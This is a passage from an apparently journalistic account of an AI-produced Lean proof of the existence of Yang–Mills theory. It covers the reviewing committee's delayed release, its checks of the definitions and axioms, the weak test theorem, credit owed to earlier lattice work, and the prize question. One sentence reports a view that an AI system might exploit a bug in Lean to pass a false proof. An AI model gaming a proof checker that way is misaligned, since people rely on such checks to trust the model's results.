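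Their experience also showed that people may gain little from access alone. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, says that a team working on the same problem with Anthropic's model Claude admitted that the only way to read such a manuscript was to use AI. The article does not name the team, but the description fits Sussman and Alpöge.

If they were right, publication on 26 October would have helped mainly readers who had a strong AI model and the knowledge to question what it told them. The same difficulty undermines the committee's original plan to publish once it had a decent explanation. A physicist reading ten pages a day would need almost four months to read all 1,147 pages, even without rereading any. The committee, too, relied on AI to get through the Lean code. Waiting until people understood the whole proof might have delayed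 publication well into 2027.

### The committee's reply on 25 November

In their fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues answered their critics at length, defended the delay and ended it. The committee said its first check had persuaded it of the value of checking before release. A computer can settle whether a formal proof for a problem like Yang–Mills is valid, but people have to decide whether it proves the announced theorem. The committee had found the formal theorem too weak and the credits inadequate. It argued that a group entrusted with such material should therefore hold it for a short, fixed period, then publish it with an account of what it does and does not establish.

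The physicists cited arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals review them, as a precedent. The server's moderators hold submissions for a few days while they examine them. The committee said its own questions were harder than the moderators' and needed more time.

The precedent supports a brief delay, but the two cases differ. ArXiv's moderators mainly check that a submission is a proper research paper and is filed under the right subject; they do not referee the argument. An author who doesn't want to wait can post the paper on a personal website. The Yang–Mills proof was available nowhere else, and the committee withheld the formal version for 15 days after the announcement and the written version for 30. The committee now recommended a fixed period, though it had not set one for its own hold.

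The principle of one policy for everyone also had little practical effect, because the delay applied only to OpenAI. The committee had offered to look at other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and had received several submissions, but only OpenAI had asked it to decide on publication. The other submitters could publish whenever they liked. The principle was still useful as a promise about how the physicists would treat the next company that came to them.

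The committee then gave up its claim to decide. It wrote that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set it, and that physicists should settle the matter in an open discussion, preferably sponsored by a professional society. Until they did, the committee would not delay any release. The experience had made its five members more confident that a hold was useful, but less sure that they were entitled to impose one.

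This objection was as valid on 26 October as it was a month later, so it can't fully explain the timing. The controversy must have had some influence, since the committee began its statement with it. The physicists may also have been influenced by the work ahead. They had finished with the pure theory, and a further hold would have covered the QCD and unified-theory material, for which they had no assessment ready. They could not say how long another delay would last, though they could point to what the first had caught.

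A professional society could settle several questions raised by the quarrel, such as how long a hold may last, who chooses the reviewers, and whether those reviewers may build on a proof before others can read it. The committee did not name a society or suggest a timetable. A society's policy also could not bind an AI company that preferred to publish on its own or choose its own readers, unless physicists refused to take part on other terms.

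The committee released everything it still had that day, exactly as OpenAI had supplied it. The physicists marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems they already knew of and said that publication was not an endorsement. They could have released the proof in the same way on 26 October, with a warning that nobody had yet compared the theorem with the claim. Specialists would then have had the proof a month earlier, though some newspapers would no doubt have ignored the warning.

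The five promised to publish further material as it arrived, to recruit more experts for the remaining checks and to hold meetings, first for an enlarged group and later for the wider community. Within hours of the material becoming public, theHigherGeometer quoted a critic who had looked through it and was more convinced than ever that OpenAI had staged a "publicity stunt".

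## 10 November: what the five physicists checked and what they did not understand

The committee gave its only verdict, on the formal proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, two weeks before the 25 November release. The five physicists confirmed that OpenAI's model had constructed the theory in four dimensions, but admitted that they did not fully understand how it had done so.

The committee gave the day's notice it had promised. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the physicists announced the release on Monday 9 November. The files went up the next day on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

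### What the committee examined

Douglas and colleagues compared the Lean files with the standard definitions and with the informal proof, as they had announced on 3 November. The theorem would be about something else if a definition differed from the textbook one, and Lean may have checked only part of the argument if the formal proof differed from the written one.

According to SecurityLab, which described the committee's report on 12 November, the physicists also checked what the proof depends on and whether the code works. Lean users ask for much the same of any proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved a theorem, has four questions:

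- Do the files form a properly organised Lean project? A single loose file is not enough.
- Does the project compile without errors?
- Does the compilation include the file with the main theorem? If it doesn't, Lean has never checked that file.
- Does the proof use only Lean's standard axioms?

The question about axioms matters because anyone can add one, and Lean will accept it without proof. Adding the axiom "the lattice averages converge", for example, would make a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists much shorter. Authors also use "sorry" as a placeholder for a step they have not yet proved. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem and flags any placeholder, so this part of the check is easy even for a very long proof.

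Lean is a program and can contain bugs. Xena mentions one in Lean's logical core, of a kind that can let a false proof through. According to Xena, some people dismiss Lean checks because an AI system might exploit such a bug, while others believe that any paper with Lean code must be right. Xena rejects both views. Releasing the Yang–Mills code was a good safeguard against bugs, because anyone can rerun it on a later version of Lean or on an independently written checker.

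A person still has to read the definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning to this effect.

### What the verdict covered

The committee's finding was narrower than OpenAI's announcement. SecurityLab's account gives its limits:

| Claim | Position after 10 November |
|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | Proved in Lean and confirmed by the committee |
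| The infinite-volume limit is unique | Not established by the proof |
| The theory has a mass gap | Open |
| QCD exists | Claimed by OpenAI, not yet assessed |
| A larger theory completes the Standard Model | Claimed by OpenAI, not yet assessed |

Uniqueness is the least familiar item. The construction starts in a finite box and lets the box grow. Mathematicians can often show that the averages stay within fixed bounds as the box grows, and a bounded sequence of numbers always has a subsequence that converges. But it may have several that converge to different limits. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ... does not converge, but taking every second term gives either all 1s or all −1s. If the averages behaved like this, the resulting theory would depend on the choice of boxes.

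This can happen in a cold magnet, where conditions at the edge can determine whether the north pole points up or down, however large the magnet is. Few physicists would expect it in pure Yang–Mills theory, because they expect the theory to have a mass gap. With a gap Δ, the effect of a wall at distance L shrinks like e^(−ΔL), which is about two billionths when ΔL is 20. A proof of the gap that held for every kind of wall would therefore probably establish uniqueness too.

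### How a valid proof can be of the wrong theorem

To translate "Yang–Mills theory exists" into Lean, someone must define the objects, such as the lattice and the field, list the properties that the finished theory must have, and state that a theory with those properties exists. A mistake in a definition or a missing property changes the theorem, and the changed theorem may still have a valid proof.

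*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public attempt to state the prize problems formally, documents several such slips in its own version of the Yang–Mills problem. In the theory, the field strength F is computed from the gluon field A by the formula F = dA + A ∧ A. The Lean version stored F and A separately, so the two could be unrelated. It also lacked the bracket, XY − YX, which measures how much the product of two matrices depends on their order. Without the bracket, eight gluons that interact with one another look the same as eight kinds of photon that don't. The symmetry group of special relativity could be any group, with no connection to the theory's energy.

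As a result, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence statement, so anyone could write a valid Lean proof of that statement. The definitions have the right names, so a reader who checked only the names would not notice the problem.

A correctly stated theorem can also be much weaker than its name suggests. *lgt*, a Lean project on lattice gauge theory, has a theorem called "ym_mass_gap_exponential_decay". Its authors completed the proof on 4 May 2026, with no placeholders or added axioms. They state openly that the theorem concerns a lattice at strong coupling, but someone who saw only the name might think it solved the harder half of the prize problem.

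The theorem holds only while β, a number proportional to 1/g² that multiplies the lattice action, is below a small fixed bound. In the continuum limit β grows without bound, so the theorem does not apply there.

A formal proof of existence could mislead in a similar way. Suppose the theorem required only that the averages from finer and finer SU(3) lattices converge, and that their limit satisfy the general axioms for a quantum field theory. Someone could then prove it by keeping the coupling g large and fixed, instead of lowering it as asymptotic freedom requires. At strong coupling, the influence of one point on another dies out over about one grid spacing a, say as e^(−r/a) for points a distance r apart. With r = 1, this factor is about 0.00005 for a spacing of 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a spacing of 0.01. In the limit, separate points have no influence on each other. The averages converge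 and satisfy the axioms, but they describe a world with a vacuum and no particles.

### The weak test theorem

The problem the committee found in OpenAI's test theorem was milder than these. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues called the theorem slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, which suggests that it lacked a condition linking the constructed theory to Yang–Mills theory in particular. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but the statement did not describe those tests or the missing condition.

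One of two natural ways to make such a link is through the theory's origin. The theorem can require that the averages come from Wilson's lattice with the coupling set by asymptotic freedom, and that the fields in the limit correspond to gauge-invariant quantities such as Tr F², the squared field strength. These requirements would exclude the empty world described above.

The other way is to examine the theory's behaviour at short distances, where physicists can calculate reliably. They take the average of the product of Tr F² at two points a distance r apart and subtract the part that remains when the points are far apart. As r shrinks, the result grows roughly like 1/r⁸, so halving the distance multiplies it by about 256. The 1/r⁸ rule would be exact if gluons did not interact. Asymptotic freedom predicts small corrections that change slowly with distance, and a theory with these corrections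 is very likely to be Yang–Mills theory. The committee may have used either approach, both or something else.

In Lean, a test of this kind is usually a new theorem. The examiners state it using definitions they have read and trust, and someone then derives it from the results in the submitted code. If Lean accepts the derivation, the examiners no longer need to trust the author's own definitions, which are now intermediate steps. They can concentrate on a short file of definitions, even when the proof is enormous.

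The submission passed, so the construction was strong enough and the fault was in the theorem OpenAI had proposed as its test. This was a much smaller fault than an error in the proof, but it still mattered because a reader who relied on OpenAI's theorem alone would not have known that the constructed theory was the right one.

Anyone who knows the subject can judge whether a test is strong enough by reading it, even if the committee wrote it after seeing the proof and fitted it to what the proof could deliver. Outsiders with the code can also write their own tests.

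### What the members did not understand

SecurityLab reported that the committee had used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code and that its members acknowledged they did not fully understand the work. SecurityLab cited a Scientific American article on the shepherds' verdict. 虎嗅网 gave the same account in December.

Lean code is hard to learn from because a formal proof must include every step, and a routine estimate can take up more space than the idea that makes the argument work. A mathematician writing for colleagues would explain the new idea at length and cover each routine step in a line. Someone reading the Lean code can confirm any single line and still not understand why the proof works.

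Using Astra may have made the physicists' check less independent, because OpenAI made both Astra and the proof. If Astra had described a definition incorrectly, the physicists might have approved the wrong theorem. They did not need Astra to establish whether the steps were valid, because Lean checks that separately. The committee's own tests reduced the risk from incorrect descriptions, provided that its members read the definitions in those tests themselves. A model from another company would have been a useful second check, though models trained on similar material can make similar mistakes.

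The incomplete understanding does not weaken the verdict that the theorem is true. The mathematician Thomas Hales faced a similar situation after announcing a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, in 1998. After years of work, the referees reported that they were only 99% certain, because they could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that finished a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026) puts the reliability of mathematics first. By that standard, the Yang–Mills theorem is better established than most published results, which only human referees have checked.

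But Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson had devised the Kepler proof themselves and could explain its plan, whereas the Yang–Mills proof had no human author who could explain it.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, think this matters more than reliability. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the hundreds of papers OpenAI released on 6 October. They call proofs that nobody has absorbed in this way "dead logical artifacts", and warn that a flood of such papers will exhaust readers' limited attention.

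Much of this complaint does not apply to the Yang–Mills proof, which was a single result on a famous problem, with five eminent readers from the start and many more waiting. DeMillo and Lipton also list specification among the problems with automated proof, and the weak test theorem is a fair example of what can go wrong. Their point about understanding applies too, because after 10 November the committee could vouch for the theorem but could not yet teach the argument to a graduate student or judge how much of the method might help with the mass gap.

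### The earlier work

The committee's other criticism was that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". Douglas and colleagues named no one in the statement, but the evidence points mainly to the Polish mathematical physicist Tadeusz Bałaban, who published a long series of papers on lattice gauge theory in the 1980s. 虎嗅网 reports that mathematicians laid out the rough route to the proof in that decade, leaving a mass of calculation too painful for people to do. *Constructive QFT and formal mathematics* (2024), slides for a talk in Erlangen, credits Bałaban with the best results on the four-dimensional problem, from around 1989. SecurityLab describes OpenAI's proof as starting on a lattice and gradually shrinking the cells, which fits his approach.

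This is not conclusive, because the proof may draw on several approaches. Paul Federbush worked on another lattice approach in the same years, and in 1993 Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor published a finite-volume construction directly in the continuum. But Bałaban's programme went furthest on the lattice, and Jaffe, who wrote papers with him on related theories in the 1980s, would have recognised it.

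Bałaban's method, a form of the renormalization group, starts with a very fine grid and makes it coarser in stages. Each stage groups the points into small blocks, for instance two points wide in each direction. It averages the field over each block and carries out the part of the path integral that concerns the details inside the blocks. The result is a path integral with a slightly different action on a grid with twice the spacing. The process repeats until the spacing reaches some fixed size.

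At each stage the coupling changes by a predictable amount. In the one-loop formula for SU(3), doubling the spacing lowers 1/g² by 2b₀ ln 2, which is about 0.097. To end with 1/g² = 1, one has to start with 1/g² of about 1.97 for ten doublings, or about 10.7 for a hundred. A finer original grid therefore has a weaker coupling, and the approximations at the start are better.

The formula is only approximate, and a proof has to bound everything it leaves out. As the original grid gets finer, the number of stages grows without limit, so even a small error would ruin the proof if it recurred at every stage. The expansion in powers of g also fails wherever the field is very strong. The weight e^(−S) makes such places rare, but a fine grid has an enormous number of points where they could occur. Bałaban's last papers of the 1980s deal with these strong fields.

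His main result, called ultraviolet stability, bounds Z, the integral by which one divides the weights in the path integral to make them add up to one. In a box of volume V, once one removes a known factor, Z stays between e^(−cV) and e^(cV), with the same c for every grid spacing, so it does not blow up or vanish as the grid gets finer.

Physicists want to calculate averages, which requires more than Bałaban had published. The path integral gives each average as a fraction. Bałaban had controlled the denominator, Z, but had not published a matching result for the numerator, which contains the quantity being averaged. A lattice is symmetric only under right-angle turns and similar operations, and he had not shown that the limit regains full rotational symmetry. He also had not let the box grow to infinite volume.

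One axiom, reflection positivity, was easier. It rules out negative probabilities, and in 1978 Konrad Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler showed that Wilson's lattice theory already satisfies it. The axiom requires certain averages never to be negative. If those averages converge, their limits can't be negative either, so the axiom still holds in the limit.

If OpenAI's proof builds on Bałaban's bounds, the model still had to extend them from Z to the averages of gauge-invariant quantities, recover the full symmetry, reach infinite volume at least along some sequence of boxes, and show that the limit is Yang–Mills theory and satisfies the axioms. Specialists had known for more than thirty years that these steps were missing, but nobody had managed them. Completing them is a major achievement, even if the overall plan was not new.

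The committee's members could see that the construction rested on earlier work, but they could not say step by step which parts were new. Bałaban's papers have a reputation for being very difficult, and few people have mastered them. To apportion the credit, someone would have to know those papers and also follow the 1,147 pages of the informal proof, and the committee had just said that it did not yet fully understand the argument.

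The complaint differs from the one over the Navier–Stokes proof, where Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of unpublished work. The papers from the 1980s were public, and using them was proper. OpenAI could largely fix the problem by adding citations. Until it did, readers would also lack the most useful guide to understanding the proof, a list of the papers that people had written to explain the same ideas.

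## Is it half of the Millennium Prize problem?

The committee's verdict left open how much of the prize problem OpenAI had solved. Most press accounts said half, because the problem asks for a proof of both existence and a mass gap, and OpenAI had proved existence. Critics pointed to a footnote in the official problem text that seems to rule out proofs of this kind. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the footnote, sat on the committee that approved the proof. 4gravitons had expected this kind of dispute.

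### What the official text asks for

Jaffe and Witten state the problem in two sentences, but most of the demands are in the paragraphs around them. An existence proof has to provide:

- A theory for every compact simple gauge group. These groups are, apart from a few small cases, the families SU(N), SO(N) and Sp(N), plus five exceptional groups, of which the largest is E8. SU(3) alone, the group of the strong force, is not enough.
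- Quantum fields that correspond to the gauge-invariant quantities one can build from the field strength F at a point, such as Tr F².
- Agreement with asymptotic freedom at short distances. This includes a stress tensor, which gives the density and flow of energy and momentum, and an operator product expansion, a rule for replacing two fields at nearby points with a sum of single fields.
- Axioms at least as strong as Arthur Wightman's, for quantum fields in ordinary time, and Osterwalder and Schrader's, for Euclidean averages.

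The prize problem covers every simple group, and a method that works for SU(3) has a good chance of working for the rest because they all have asymptotic freedom. In the one-loop formula for the coupling, b₀ is 11C/(48π²), where C depends on the group and is always positive. It is N for SU(N) and 30 for E8, so 1/g² grows ten times as fast for E8 as for SU(3) when the grid gets finer. A Lean theorem still covers only the groups in its statement, so whether the proof counts as half of the problem depends first on which groups are included there.

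None of these demands says that the theory must be unique. The problem is to prove that "a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists".

### The footnote on weak existence

Critics cite the last footnote in the text, where Jaffe and Witten write, "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution to the existence part". They then make an exception for proofs that also show, by other means, that the limit has certain properties, "such as" a mass gap and the axioms.

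Weak existence relies on compactness, the fact that any bounded sequence, even 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., contains a subsequence that converges. A quantum theory consists of infinitely many averages, so the same subsequence has to work for all of them. Suppose that as the box grows, one average alternates between 1 and −1. Keep only the boxes that give 1. Among these, a second average might still alternate between 0.2 and 0.5, so keep only the boxes that give 0.2, and continue in this way with a third average and a fourth. Each list is part of the one before and is still infinite. Then take the first box from the first list, the second box from the second list, and so on. Every average converges along this final sequence of boxes.

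The argument needs only bounds, and some bounds on a lattice are trivial. The trace of the product of the SU(3) matrices around any closed loop of links is never larger than 3 in absolute value, so its average isn't either, whatever the grid spacing or the size of the box. A convergent selection therefore exists, but its continuum limit doesn't describe gluons because every loop's average goes to zero. A loop of fixed length contains more links as the grid gets finer. If each link multiplies the average by about 0.9, then 100 links reduce it by a factor of about 40,000, and 1,000 links by a factor of more than 10⁴⁵. The factor per link moves towards one as the coupling weakens, but too slowly to prevent this. A rule that accepted compactness alone would have let people claim half a Millennium problem with almost no work.

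OpenAI's proof does much more than this, because the committee tested whether the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The footnote matters because, as SecurityLab reported in its account of the verdict, the proof does not establish a unique limit as the box becomes infinite. Whether the result counts depends on how one reads the exception. If a proof by selection must establish both the axioms and a mass gap, OpenAI has not solved the existence part, since it has not proved a mass gap. If the axioms and the gap are only examples of sufficient properties, a limit that satisfies the axioms and is recognisably Yang–Mills theory qualifies.

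The words "such as" support the lenient reading, and so does the way the problem is stated. Jaffe and Witten list the axioms under existence and ask for the gap separately. If existence already required a gap, the "existence part" mentioned in the footnote would not be a separate part of the problem.

The critics can point to the sentence the footnote is attached to, where the two physicists say they expect the gap to make it possible to reach infinite volume. The footnote warns against avoiding the gap by selecting convenient boxes. OpenAI's proof comes close to doing this, since it reaches infinite volume without a gap. But the physicists ruled out the shortcut only for people who learn nothing about the theory it produces. On balance, the lenient reading is better, as long as the Lean theorem includes the axioms and the short-distance conditions.

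Jaffe's conduct supports this. He signed the statements that Douglas and colleagues issued under the title "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory", and he knew the footnote as well as anyone. But a theory can exist in the ordinary mathematical sense without meeting every condition of a prize. The committee mentioned neither the prize nor weak existence in its statements of 3 and 25 November, so his signature strongly suggests this reading but isn't a ruling on it.

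### What physicists would lose without a unique limit

The official text gives an example of a limit that is not unique, for a single field φ in two dimensions whose energy is lowest at two opposite values. In Jaffe and Witten's version, the main term is λ(φ² − 1/λ)², which is zero at φ = ±1/√λ. For λ = 0.01, these values are 10 and −10.

In a finite box the field φ can tunnel between values near 10 and values near −10, so there is one theory, in which φ averages zero. As the box grows, tunnelling becomes rarer, and in infinite volume it stops. There are then two theories, one with φ near 10 everywhere and one with φ near −10. Both satisfy the axioms and have a mass gap. If the Yang–Mills limit split in this way, each version would still be a proper quantum theory, and the prize problem requires only one.

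A careless choice of boxes can also produce a mixture of the two. φ then averages to zero, but the product of φ at two distant points averages to about 100, because both values are 10 or both are −10. In a theory with a single vacuum, the values at distant points would be independent, so their product would average to zero. The mixture therefore has two vacua and violates the axiom that allows only one. Mathematicians can usually separate a mixture into its pure parts, but a proof that relies on selection must account for mixtures.

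Physicists would mainly lose predictive power. Pure Yang–Mills theory has only one adjustable quantity, the energy scale Λ, so every ratio of two masses is a fixed number. In lattice simulations, the second-lightest glueball, a particle made only of gluons, is about 1.4 times as heavy as the lightest. If different selections of boxes led to different theories, this ratio might differ between them, and physicists would need extra information to say which theory they meant.

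Physicists would also lose the justification for a routine step in their calculations. A simulation always uses a finite box, so they repeat it in several sizes and extrapolate to infinite size. This works if the averages approach a single value as the box grows. A proof by selection guarantees only that the averages converge for some list of boxes. It gives no rule for finding that list, so nobody could tell whether the boxes in a particular simulation were on it.

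Few physicists worry about this in practice, because they expect a mass gap and simulations in different boxes agree well.

### Who says "half", and who objects

字母榜 wrote on 27 October, before anyone had checked the proof, that OpenAI had dared to answer only half of the question. SecurityLab reported on 12 November that the committee thought the model had solved the first part of the problem and the second was still open. In December 虎嗅网 also credited OpenAI with the first half, but then reported the objection that the official text explicitly excludes proofs of weak existence, which would make "half" an exaggeration.

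虎嗅网 does not name the people who raised this objection. Among the named critics, Schiller rejected the announcement ten days before the Lean code was released, so he could not have based his view on how the proof handles infinite volume. Peter Woit published his "publicity stunt" post a day after the code, but its title concerns how OpenAI presented the result.

The press used the word "half" more than the committee did. OpenAI had announced a larger result on QCD and the Standard Model, and KITP called the existence of Yang–Mills theory a "subproblem" of it. In their second statement, Douglas and colleagues accurately described what they were checking as a proof of "the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory", without calling it a fraction of the prize problem.

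"Half" is fair as a count of the problem's parts but generous as a measure of difficulty. In 2000 Jaffe and Witten saw "ample indication that known methods could be extended" to construct the theory in a finite box. But they wrote that "no present ideas point the direction" to proving a mass gap that stays above zero however large the box becomes. Still, they said even the finite-box construction would be a major breakthrough, and OpenAI's model went beyond it to infinite volume, which they also had no method for reaching.

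Calling the result half of the problem also leaves out work that the prize does not cover. The official text lists several natural extensions of the problem, including the existence of four-dimensional gauge theories, such as QCD, with additional fields that preserve asymptotic freedom. If OpenAI's claim about QCD is confirmed, the company will have proved existence for the prize problem and one of its extensions, but not the mass gap for either.

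虎嗅网 says AI could take on this problem partly because the standard of success is clearly written. The text is clear about the mass gap, but ambiguous enough about weak existence to allow an argument 26 years later.

### After the written proof came out

According to 虎嗅网, some critics skimmed the 1,147-page informal proof when it came out on 25 November and became more convinced that the affair was a publicity exercise. The article includes no response from OpenAI.

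A reader can tell in an afternoon whether such a document is well written, cites the right people and explains its main idea. The critics had reason to be disappointed with the citations at least, since the committee had already said that OpenAI did not credit earlier work properly. But nobody can judge 1,147 pages of mathematics by leafing through them, and for the pure theory nobody has to, because Lean has checked the formal version and the committee has tested what it proves. It is fair to say that OpenAI publicised a real theorem too heavily, since nobody had yet assessed the company's boldest claims.

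Douglas and colleagues wrote their statement before this round of criticism, but in it they referred to "these remarkable developments", which suggests they did not consider them a stunt.

### Why the mass gap matters more to physics

Jaffe and Witten call the existence of a mass gap one of the "deep unsolved physics mysteries". They describe the other half of the task as producing a mathematically complete example of a quantum gauge theory. Physicists had long assumed that such an example existed, but they still don't know how a theory whose classical waves are massless comes to have only massive particles.

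The gap Δ sets the range of the force between gluons at about 1/Δ. Simulations of the pure theory put the lightest glueball at nearly twice the mass of a proton, which makes this range about a fifteenth of a proton's width. Over the full width of a proton, the force falls by a factor of more than a million. The force between protons and neutrons in a real nucleus reaches further because it depends on pions, which contain quarks and are much lighter than glueballs.

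It is also the simplest case of mass arising from energy. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, an explainer on SecurityLab, begins by noting that the quarks in a human body account for very little of its mass. Most of the rest comes from the motion of quarks and gluons and the energy of their interaction. Pure Yang–Mills theory has no quark masses, so any mass has to come from the gluon field.

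The usual methods of calculation cannot find this mass. Rearranging the one-loop formula for the coupling gives

aΛ = e^(−1/(2b₀g²))

The mass gap is a fixed multiple of Λ, so it depends on g in the same way. For SU(3), the right-hand side is about 0.0008 at g² = 1 and about 7 × 10⁻³² at g² = 0.1. It shrinks faster than any power of g as g approaches zero, so every term in its expansion in powers of g is zero. Gluons therefore appear massless no matter how many terms of the series physicists calculate.

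This also helps explain how OpenAI's model could prove existence without proving the mass gap. A construction that starts from a very fine grid works where the coupling is small and good approximations exist. The gap arises at distances of about 1/Λ, where the coupling is no longer small.

One idea for a proof starts from the A ∧ A term in the field strength, which contributes a fourth-power term to the energy. A toy version is a single particle in a plane with potential energy x²y². The potential is zero along the x-axis, so a classical particle can roll away to infinity. A quantum particle always jitters in the y direction, and the energy of this jitter grows in proportion to |x| because the valley around the axis narrows further out. This traps the particle, and Barry Simon proved in 1983 that its energies are discrete, with gaps between them. Jaffe and Witten mention problems of this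 kind as a possible clue. But a field has infinitely many such variables, and the gap would have to persist in an infinite volume.

Mathematicians also want the gap proved. A gap would make distant regions nearly independent, and this might let mathematicians extend results from flat four-dimensional space to curved four-dimensional spaces, which geometers study with ideas from gauge theory.

### The prize

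The mass gap was still unproved at the start of December 2026. Antipov wrote on 1 December that OpenAI had not proved this second required part of the problem and that nobody had won the million-dollar prize.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses the AI proofs for the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations but does not mention Yang–Mills theory. The omission is unsurprising because the prize is for a complete solution. Carlson and colleagues record that Clay set no time limit for one.

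The institute said that its rules are based on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that an unhurried evaluation was still worthwhile. By that standard even the existence half is unfinished, because the committee's members do not yet fully understand the proof, although Lean has established that it is correct.

The rules also cover credit, which could become complicated if someone else proves the mass gap by building on OpenAI's construction and the lattice papers of the 1980s. OpenAI might not claim the prize money. In September it said it did not intend to seek the prize for Navier–Stokes, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The same report says that a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny before the institute can consider an award.

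## What physicists said the proof means for physics

Physicists reacted to the Yang–Mills proof far more calmly than mathematicians did, according to 虎嗅网. Physicists had long taken the theory's existence for granted. They disagreed about whether the proof would let anyone do something new.

### Experiments had already confirmed the theory

One physicist wrote on X that OpenAI had only done some tidying up for extremely mathematical people. 虎嗅网, which reports the remark, compares Yang–Mills theory to a bridge that has stood for decades without an accident, although nobody has produced its full structural calculations. Antipov also points out that experiments at the largest accelerators confirm the theory's predictions. 字母榜 counts four Nobel Prizes in physics, from 1979 to 2013, for work that depends on the theory.

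Accelerators test QCD, not the pure theory, so the evidence for the pure theory comes from simulations. A proof could in principle help with these. Suppose a simulation gives a glueball mass of 1.62 units at one lattice spacing and 1.68 at half that spacing. With the standard lattice action, halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter, so the mass in the continuum limit would be about 1.70. Physicists who run simulations would value a theorem that bounds the error left at each spacing, but a proof that the limit exists does not by itself provide one.

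Matt von Hippel, the former physicist who writes 4gravitons, had also seen colleagues react to the result with indifference. He agreed that nobody had doubted the theory in the everyday sense, but he thought some of the indifference was out of date because it was based on the assumption that mathematics is slow.

### A foundation for further theorems

Once a theory has been proved to satisfy a useful set of axioms, people can use the axioms to prove other things about it. But von Hippel writes that by the time mathematicians had proved a result, physicists had usually "raced ahead and done something reckless".

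AI may change this. A model gets good at a task by training on many examples, and in mathematics a computer can generate the examples and use Lean to check the answers. Von Hippel therefore expects AI to improve quickly at any part of physics that people can express in Lean. The committee's 10 November release may already help, since it contains reusable formal definitions of a four-dimensional gauge theory.

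He would first test AI on the mass gap. If it can't prove that, he writes, it probably can't do much else of this kind. He also isn't sure that AI companies will try. Their work on physics and mathematics seems to him a mixture of publicity, benchmarking and employees' spare-time projects, and a long effort on the foundations of physics might not fit any of these.

Michael Douglas had been trying to bring physics into Lean before OpenAI's announcement. His July paper, *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026), observes that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems. Physicists trust the arguments for them, and rigorous proofs of many are out of reach. His example is the 1994 Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes exactly how a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory behaves at low energies. Douglas codified the solution in Lean, using axioms for the physical reasoning.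 Lean can then confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to trust the axioms themselves.

A rigorous construction would let mathematicians replace such axioms with theorems. OpenAI's proof does not do this for the Seiberg–Witten solution, because that solution describes a supersymmetric theory, which has extra fields and a symmetry that a lattice breaks. The lattice breaks it because two supersymmetry transformations in a row can amount to a tiny shift in space or time, and a lattice allows only shifts by whole steps. The proof is more likely to help with other asymptotically free theories.

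### Whether people can extract the ideas

DeMillo and Lipton, who were criticizing OpenAI's October papers, also doubt that proofs are useful if nobody has absorbed them. "Utility" is one of their three objections to automated proof, and they distinguish posting a result from submitting it for mathematicians to vet and digest.

Few useful results in physics follow from the existence of Yang–Mills theory alone. Someone trying to prove the mass gap needs the estimates inside the proof. They would want to know, for example, how strong the coupling can become before the approximations fail, and which bounds would still hold with quarks added. A mathematician who understood the argument could answer such questions and adapt the proof.

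Von Hippel's hopes depend less on people understanding the proof. An AI model could use a lemma from the Lean code in a new proof even if no person had understood either. DeMillo and Lipton would regard the new proof as another dead artifact, but it might satisfy a physicist who only wanted to know whether a conjecture was true. The committee has sided with those who want proofs to be understood. The meetings that Douglas and colleagues promised matter most for the mass gap, because any attempt at it, by a person or a model, will have to take into account where the existing method stops working.

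### What QCD and the Standard Model would add

If the committee confirms OpenAI's wider claims, they would matter more to physicists than the result for the pure theory. A construction of QCD would extend the mathematics to the theory that accelerators test. But it would not make the hardest QCD calculations easier. In the core of a neutron star, quarks greatly outnumber antiquarks, so the weights in the path integral become complex numbers. The usual simulations fail there because they have to treat the weights as probabilities, and an existence proof does not supply another method.

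The Standard Model presents a deeper problem, because the weak force acts only on left-handed particles, roughly those that spin against their direction of motion. Lattices handle such particles badly. In the equation for a matter particle with momentum p, the simplest lattice of spacing a replaces p with

sin(pa)/a

For small p the two agree. But the sine is also zero at p = π/a, where the wave changes sign from each point to the next, and this wave acts as a second particle on the lattice. Each of the four components of p can be 0 or π/a, so one particle becomes 2⁴ = 16, half left-handed and half right-handed.

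In QCD, physicists can remove the 15 extra particles by making them very heavy. A mass mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, which is harmless here because the strong force treats both alike. But the same method breaks the symmetry behind the weak force. Physicists have proposed several solutions, but they have not agreed on one that works for the whole Standard Model.

Physicists therefore can't dismiss a proof here by saying that simulations have already settled the question. If OpenAI's unified theory produces the left-handed particles of the Standard Model, and if the proof is of the right theorem, it would answer a question that many physicists consider open. Even physicists with no interest in axioms would want to know how the construction avoids the doubling.

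Even so, the unified theory might not describe nature. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, made the general point to The New York Times that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. The Russian site InoSMI published the article as *ИИ перевернул математику. На очереди физика?* (2026). Grand unified theories typically predict that protons decay, but physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing one decay.

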